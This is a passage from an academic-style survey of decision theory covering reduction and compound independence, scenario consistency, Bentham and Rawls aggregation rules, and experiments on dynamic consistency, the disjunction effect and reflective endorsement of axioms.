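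Reduction and compound independence are each compatible, on their own, with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. Such preferences can be extended to two-stage lotteries in a way that satisfies reduction, by calculating the final probabilities of each two-stage lottery and applying the ranking to them. They can also be extended in a way that satisfies compound independence, by replacing each second-stage lottery with an equally good sure sum and applying the ranking to the one-stage lottery that results.

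The earlier agent with weighted utilities illustrates the difference. She considers B as good as $2,700 for sure. If she replaces tickets with sums, a 25% chance of a ticket for B becomes a 25% chance of $2,700, which she values at 0.168. She values a 25% chance of A at 0.179. She therefore prefers A both before and after the draw, so she has no plan to abandon and no reason to pay the trader who offers to settle on B. In a one-stage choice she still prefers D, at 0.200, to C, so she makes the common-ratio choices without any conflict in the decision tree.

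Her weakness is that she will accept a lower chance of winning to merge the stages. If she held a one-in-four chance of a ticket for B that she couldn't exchange, she would give it up for a single 17% chance of $4,000, although her present chance of winning is 20%. This may be reasonable if she would otherwise wait anxiously for a month between draws, but it is much harder to justify if the draws are a second apart. Segal also suggests replacing reduction with dominance principles for two-stage lotteries, and gives several, each strictly weaker than reduction.

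Segal's result applies directly to scenario consistency. Suppose an agent would choose p over q in one scenario, and would get r in another whatever she chose. If she doesn't know which scenario she will face, scenario consistency requires her to choose p. This requirement is compound independence stated in terms of choices, and by itself it does not restrict how she ranks one-stage lotteries. To reach expected utility, we must also assume that facing an unknown scenario is equivalent to facing a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

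### What averaging the payoffs assumes

In the theorem about randomised actions, players who face an unknown game average its payoffs. Brandl and Brandt say that expected utility is "not apparent from the axioms", while Brandl describes scenario consistency as "closely tied to expected utility theory" because it replaces uncertain payoffs with their expectations. Both statements are correct. Averaging is a stronger or weaker assumption depending on what the payoffs measure.

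Averaging payoffs across scenarios assumes too much if the payoffs are sums of money. Suppose T pays $4 if an opponent plays L and nothing if the opponent plays R, while B always pays $1.50. The opponent plays L and R with equal probability. An agent who maximises the expected square root of her winnings values T at 1 and B at about 1.22, so she chooses B, and she does the same if we swap the labels L and R. If a fair coin decides between the two versions, T still gives her an even chance of $4 or nothing, so she still chooses B. Her choices satisfy scenario consistency as it is stated in words. But in the averaged game, T pays $2 whatever the opponent does and B still pays $1.50, so the dominance axiom requires her to play T.

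If the payoffs are utilities, the difficulty disappears. T now gives 2 or 0, which averages to 1, and B gives about 1.22 in either case. But utilities that can be averaged like this usually come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes independence, so the averaging already assumes expected utility for coin tosses. Brandl and Brandt do add to this assumption by deriving that players treat one another's randomising in the same way as coin tosses and choose best replies to it.

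We could also let each payoff be a probability of winning one fixed prize. A coin toss between a 40% chance and no chance is a 20% chance overall, so averaging requires only that compound lotteries reduce to simple ones. But a single agent then need only prefer a higher chance of winning, which the common-ratio chooser already does. She departs from expected utility theory only when there is a third outcome.

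### Bentham, Rawls and the weather

A result about group decisions shows how much the choice depends on the way individual utilities are combined. *A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023) compares two rules for choosing on behalf of several people. Jeremy Bentham's rule picks the option with the highest total utility, and John Rawls's picks the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility. Both rules always choose something, treat everyone equally, follow unanimous preferences and vary continuously with the utilities.

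The difference appears when the group doesn't know everyone's utilities. Suppose two researchers, Jeremy and John, must choose between working in a laboratory and working in a café, and how much each enjoys the laboratory depends on the weather. The numbers here only illustrate how the proofs work.

| | Laboratory: Jeremy, John | Café: Jeremy, John |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Rain | 0, 10 | 4, 4 |
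| Average of sun and rain | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Worst of sun and rain | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The rainy case is the sunny case with the names swapped, so a rule that treats the two people equally must choose the same place in both. Consistency then requires it to choose that place in the combined case too. If we combine the cases by averaging, both people prefer the laboratory, so the rule must choose the laboratory in all three cases. It must choose the café instead if we combine them by taking the worst case, because both people then prefer the café. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos prove that, given the four shared conditions, consistency under averaging leads to Bentham's rule and consistency under the worst case leads to Rawls's.

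The proof has the same structure as Brandl and Brandt's, which also averages over relabelled copies of a problem. It doesn't show that choosing by the worst case is as good as averaging. The worst case is the same whether rain has a 1% or a 99% chance, so it is a poor guide when the forecast is reliable. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos propose it for people who have no idea what the weather will be. But the requirement that choices fit together doesn't by itself favour averaging, so the reason to average has to come from the known probabilities and from what the utilities mean.

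Averaging also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Jeremy prefers the laboratory in sun and the café in rain, while John's preferences are the reverse and equally strong. Equal treatment again requires the same choice in either weather. If Jeremy expects sun and John expects rain, both expect to prefer the laboratory. If they swap forecasts, both expect to prefer the café. Consistency requires that a place chosen in both kinds of weather also be chosen under both pairs of forecasts, but unanimity requires the laboratory under the first pair and the café under the second. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos conclude that no rule satisfies equal treatment, unanimity and consistency when people may hold different beliefs and the rule must always choose something.

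### Arguments that survive without merging

Most of the arguments apply only in part to an agent who refuses to merge her uncertainty into one lottery or one averaged payoff.

| Argument | What it merges | What remains without this step |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a successor | The chance of a scenario and the lottery chosen in it | A rule that always takes the first action listed is still unstable |
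| Hammond's decision trees | Successive chance events | A complete and transitive ordering, and compound independence |
| Money pump for independence | The draw and the lottery that follows it | A case against agents who do treat the two as one lottery |
| Rubin's axiom | The payoffs of two problems | No conflict with Wald's worst-payoff rule |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem | Two possible beliefs about the state | Separate rankings under each belief |
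| Brandl and Brandt's theorem | The payoffs of two games | Clone invariance and dominance |

Hammond's ordering survives because the trees that exclude cycles contain decisions but no successive draws.

Sarin and Wakker's argument about the ice-cream vendor holds up best, because it does not assume reduction. An agent who still folds back her decision trees has to explain why the order of two chance events matters to her. She may have an answer if she waits a long time between learning the weather and learning the size of the crowd, or if she can use the news of the weather to make plans. If she learns both at once and only the way the tree is drawn has changed, it is hard to see what reason she could have.

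## What experiments show about choice under scenario uncertainty

Defenders of the independence axiom tend to treat violations as mistakes that people would correct if they noticed them, while critics treat them as considered preferences. Experimenters have tried to find out which description fits, either by locating exactly where people depart from expected utility or by showing people their own violations and asking whether they want to change their choices.

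### Splitting the common-ratio effect into steps

The common-ratio chooser prefers a sure $3,000 (A) to an 80% chance of $4,000 (B), but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 (D) to a 25% chance of $3,000 (C). We can turn the first choice into the second through a series of steps, so her preference has to switch at one of them.

| Problem | Principle that links it to the problem above |
|---|---|
| She chooses between A and B directly | |
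| She chooses between A and B after a successful one-in-four draw | Separability |
| She commits herself to A or B before the draw | Timing independence |
| She picks one of two lotteries, each with two stages | Frame independence |
| She chooses between C and D | Reduction |

Frame independence means that a person makes the same choice whether we present an option as a plan or as a lottery. Timing independence is close to dynamic consistency, since it requires her to choose after the draw what she would have committed to before it.

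Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested the four principles with real money, giving different problems to different groups of people. When each person answers many questions, experimenters usually pay for one of them, drawn at random. The whole experiment is then a lottery over lotteries, and experimenters can infer what a person would choose in each problem alone only if she satisfies some principle about compound lotteries. Using separate groups avoided assuming such a principle, which was the kind of principle the experiment was meant to test.

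Timing independence failed. The result fits people who want one thing before the draw and another after it, which most theories of dynamic choice rule out. It does not fit well with either Machina's agent or an agent who gives up reduction. Machina's agent would change her choice at the first step, because a successful draw leads her to take B, and the other agent would change hers at the last step. But since the groups contained different people, the experiment shows only that the share choosing each option depended on when people chose.

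*When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment that gave several of these problems to the same people. The experiment tested dynamic consistency, separability and reduction, and varied both the prizes and the probabilities. The size of the probabilities had an important influence on violations of reduction, so we can't learn from an experiment with one pair of lotteries which principle people give up in general.

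Even a clear violation of separability might not support Machina. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, point out that emotions can also affect how much risk people take. Someone who has just survived a draw may feel lucky, and contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* seem to take more or less risk depending on how their game has gone. A lucky mood isn't the reason Machina gives for letting past risks count. The show can't settle the matter, because contestants with different histories rarely face the same decision.

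### Naive, resolute and sophisticated choosers

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007, published in a journal in 2009), Hey and Lotito studied whether people who want one thing before a draw and another after it foresee the change. They used decision trees in which a person who foresees her change of mind can act on it.

In one tree, she first moves up or down. Moving down gives her a 25% chance of £31 and otherwise £1. If she moves up, a one-in-four draw leads to a choice between £30 for sure and an 80% chance of £50, and she gets nothing if the draw fails. Suppose she would take the £30 at the later choice, but at the start she likes the plan of gambling best. There are three ways she might deal with this:

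| Type | What she does | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Moves up, planning to gamble, then takes the £30 | 25% chance of £30, otherwise nothing |
| Resolute | Moves up and gambles as planned | 20% chance of £50, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Moves down | 25% chance of £31, otherwise £1 |

The naive person ends up £1 worse off, whatever happens, than if she had moved down.

Fifty students at the University of York faced twelve trees, with four structures and three sets of prizes and probabilities. The largest prize was £150. They chose what to do in each tree and also bid for the right to play it. A random draw picked one tree for each group of five students. The highest bidder played that tree and paid the second-highest bid out of a £20 fee, while the other four kept their £20. In this kind of auction it is best to bid what the tree is worth to you. The bids help to separate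 the types, because a sophisticated person bids according to what she expects to do later, whereas a naive person bids for a plan she won't carry out.

People who face the same question twice in such experiments answer differently about 25–35% of the time, so a single odd choice shows very little. Hey and Lotito therefore fitted a model to each student's 24 answers, allowing for errors and for people who give probabilities more or less weight than expected utility does. They then checked which type made each student's answers most likely.

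Hey and Lotito classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. The three types behave identically when they maximise expected utility, so the 28 students whose answers clearly departed from expected utility are more relevant. Of these, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and one sophisticated. Some individual classifications are uncertain. In one worked example, a student has a 63% chance of being naive and a 31% chance of being sophisticated.

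These results pose a problem for several money-pump arguments. Gustafsson's pump for independence works only on agents who look ahead, and hardly any of these students did. They fell into the simpler trap, in which a person turns down a sure gain because she expects to follow a plan that she later drops. Economic models that assume people foresee their own inconsistency don't describe this group well either.

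Forty percent of the students seem to have carried out a plan when they would have chosen differently if they had started afresh, which critics of resolute choice doubt anyone can do. We can't tell from the experiment whether these students reasoned like McClennen's agent or like Machina's, since both make the same choices. Hey and Lotito were surprised by the number of resolute students, and suggest that the design may have encouraged resolute choice. The students had 15 minutes to study and practise each set of four trees, which is enough time to work out a strategy and grow attached to it.

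The method also has a flaw. Hey and Lotito fixed the supposedly random moves when the students played for real, so that they could observe the later choices. They admit that this was deception.

Later experiments use a simpler task in which people make two decisions with a chance event between them. *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) adds myopic people as a fourth type. *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (Caferra, Hey and colleagues) uses a similar task in which participants don't know the probabilities, and compares sessions with and without monetary incentives.

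### A hedge that disappears

People seem much less likely to keep to their plans when probabilities are unknown. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2021) reports an experiment that Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues ran at Erasmus University Rotterdam in 2018. "Consequentialism" in the title means separability.

One participant filled a bag with 100 cards, of which 33 were red and the rest were blue and yellow in a proportion only that participant knew. The others chose a colour and could win €10 if a card of that colour was drawn. People who dislike unknown probabilities should choose red. Blue and yellow each have an expected share of 33.5%, so choosing red costs about 5 cents on average. This gives people who don't care whether the probabilities are known a reason to avoid red.

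A second bag held 200 cards, half of them with odd numbers and half with even numbers. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, and the unknown split was the same in both. Participants first chose a colour to bet on if the card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even. Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities can now do better than red. If there are M blue cards among the odd ones, there are 67 − M yellow cards among the even ones. Betting on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even therefore wins with 67 of the 200 cards, whatever M is, while betting on red in both cases wins with only 66.

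After the draw, the participants learned whether the number was odd or even and chose a colour again. If it was odd, the person who planned to bet on blue now faces an unknown number of blue cards out of 100, and yellow no longer provides the other half of her hedge. Dynamic consistency requires her to stay with blue, but separability requires her to choose red, as she did with the first bag.

This directly tests choice under scenario uncertainty. A person would pick red in each scenario alone, but prefers the policy of blue and yellow when chance decides which scenario she faces. An agent who satisfies scenario consistency wouldn't switch.

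Of the 157 people who made these choices, 42% had no particular dislike of unknown probabilities, and about two thirds of those satisfied both principles, as expected-utility maximisers would. About a third of the 157 disliked unknown probabilities, so they couldn't satisfy both principles. Most of them kept separability and dropped their plan. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of separability. In 2012 Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort reached a similar result by asking people to imagine receiving the information. In both studies, 73% of people satisfied separability.

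The test assumes that participants had equal trust in the people who filled the two bags. Different participants filled each bag, so someone who trusted one of them more than the other might falsely appear to violate or satisfy separability. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider unequal trust unlikely, since the participants typically didn't know the people who filled the bags.

The results favour theories in which people look only forward, such as Karni and Safra's, over Machina's. But Karni and Safra's agent expects to abandon the hedge, and this design offered no way to act on that expectation. A portfolio experiment by Georgalos (2016), also with unknown probabilities, does separate the types. Most participants who weren't neutral towards ambiguity were sophisticated, and few were naive or resolute. This is nearly the reverse of what Hey and Lotito found. The two experiments differ both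 in their tasks and in whether people knew the probabilities, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible. The comparison suggests that whether someone is naive or resolute may depend on the problem rather than being a fixed trait.

### Choosing the same way after either result

In all of these cases a person has a reason to want different things before and after she learns something. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, describe a stranger pattern, in which people would choose the same option whichever way an event turned out, but don't choose it while waiting to find out. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle in the simplest kind of case, like that of the businessman who would buy the property whoever won the election.

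In one example, a student has just sat a difficult exam and can buy a cheap holiday. Many people say they would buy it if they had passed, and many say they would buy it if they had failed. When they don't yet know the result, they tend to prefer paying a small fee to keep the offer open until they do. In another example, people who have played a gamble once can play it again. They are more willing to do so if they know the first result, whether it was a win or a loss, than if they don't.

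Tversky and Shafir explain this by the reasons people give themselves. A student who has passed can treat the holiday as a celebration, and one who has failed can treat it as a consolation. While the result is unknown, neither reason is available, and people are often reluctant to think through what they would do in each case. Tversky and Shafir report that people satisfied the sure-thing principle when they were made aware of their preferences given each result.

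This last observation makes the effect poor evidence against independence. The common-ratio chooser can explain what she likes about D, and she may still like it after considering every branch of the draw. The student who pays the fee can't defend her choice this way. She pays for information that won't change what she does, whereas Wakker's agent turns down information because it would change what she does. If both patterns occur, they probably have different causes, and only turning down information is a problem that theories without independence were designed to describe.

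The evidence for the effect is also mixed. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both examples with 890 people recruited online. They measured the effect's strength with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other.

| Example | Original estimate | Replication | 95% interval in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to know the exam result | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
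| Playing a gamble again | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.20 |

The holiday example replicated and the gamble did not, although the gamble's interval is wide enough to allow a modest effect. All these decisions were hypothetical. Only the holiday example offered a way to postpone the decision, so its result may partly reflect a preference for delay.

### Letting people choose the axiom

Savage once made choices that violated his own theory. After thinking about them, he changed his mind and wrote, "I have corrected an error". In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran an experiment to see how many people would agree with him. The main results come from 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who earned an average of about $14.

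The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants saw six axioms as rules about coloured circles, which could represent any lotteries with prizes from $0 to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves.
2. They chose among lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations.
3. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they saw both side by side. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both, or leave everything as it was.

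Any of these decisions could determine a participant's payment. For example, if the independence rule came up, the participant first chose between two lotteries, p and q. If she had selected the rule and chose p, the rule then gave her the mixture of p with a third lottery, r, instead of the mixture of q with r.

People might select rules just to please the experimenter or to save effort. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. For instance, the opposite of independence gives a person the mixture containing q because she chose p. Participants selected the six axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%.

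Yet selecting an axiom didn't make people more likely to obey it. Three quarters of those who selected independence violated it at least once. The table shows what happened in each case of conflict, including cases from a second, online experiment with 500 people that focused on independence.

| Rule | Kept both | Dropped the rule | Changed their choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
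| Independence | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the six axioms are mistakes by people's own standards. The case is strongest for transitivity and the other axioms that don't involve mixing lotteries, where people changed their choices to fit the axiom in at least two thirds of conflicts. The case is much weaker for independence, where people changed their choices in about a third of violations. In the online experiment, they were just as willing to change them to fit the opposite rule. Hardly anyone could want to follow that rule on reflection, so some of these changes must come from confusion or a general readiness to follow rules.

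The online experiment also included questions in which the obvious answer is wrong, a common test of whether people stop to reflect. Among participants with below-average scores, 36% changed their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. The more reflective participants did not side with the axiom more often, although we would expect them to if violations of independence were simply careless slips.

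Some participants who kept both the rule and the choices that broke it may have been tired. Across the six axioms, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, though a difference this size could be due to chance. When participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, and so selected more rules and faced more conflicts, the figures were 33% and 65%. A person may also believe in a rule in general and still make an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's view that such conflicts are natural and don't always require us to abandon either side.

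The first part of this experiment resembles the problem of the leader who appoints a successor. A participant could hand a future decision to the rule or keep it for herself, and keeping it was like appointing a successor who acts exactly as she does. Reflective stability therefore requires her to bring about the result that her own choice would have given. About six in ten participants selected the independence rule and then made choices that it wouldn't have made, which is like appointing a successor who chooses differently than they do.

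They may not have known this, since they had to choose the rule before they saw the lotteries. In the third part, participants could see when the rule conflicted with their choices, but in nearly half of the conflicts over independence they still wanted to keep both. So reflective stability doesn't describe them well, and the theorem that derives expected utility from it doesn't explain their support for independence.

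This gives some support to Savage's case for obeying the axiom, because people who select a rule and revise their choices to fit it have little reason to object if an adviser holds them to it. But neither agreement with a principle nor frequent violations of it can show whether rationality requires it. Presentation also matters. When Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against their choices in Allais's and Ellsberg's problems in 1974, few changed their minds.

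The participants also never saw the alternatives that critics of independence propose, such as betweenness or a rule of sticking to one's plan after a draw. They could choose only between independence, its opposite and their own judgement. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that future experiments could offer weaker versions of the axioms. If people liked betweenness as much as independence, and preferred it once they saw that it permits the common-ratio choices, their support for independence would look more like support for some kind of consistency.
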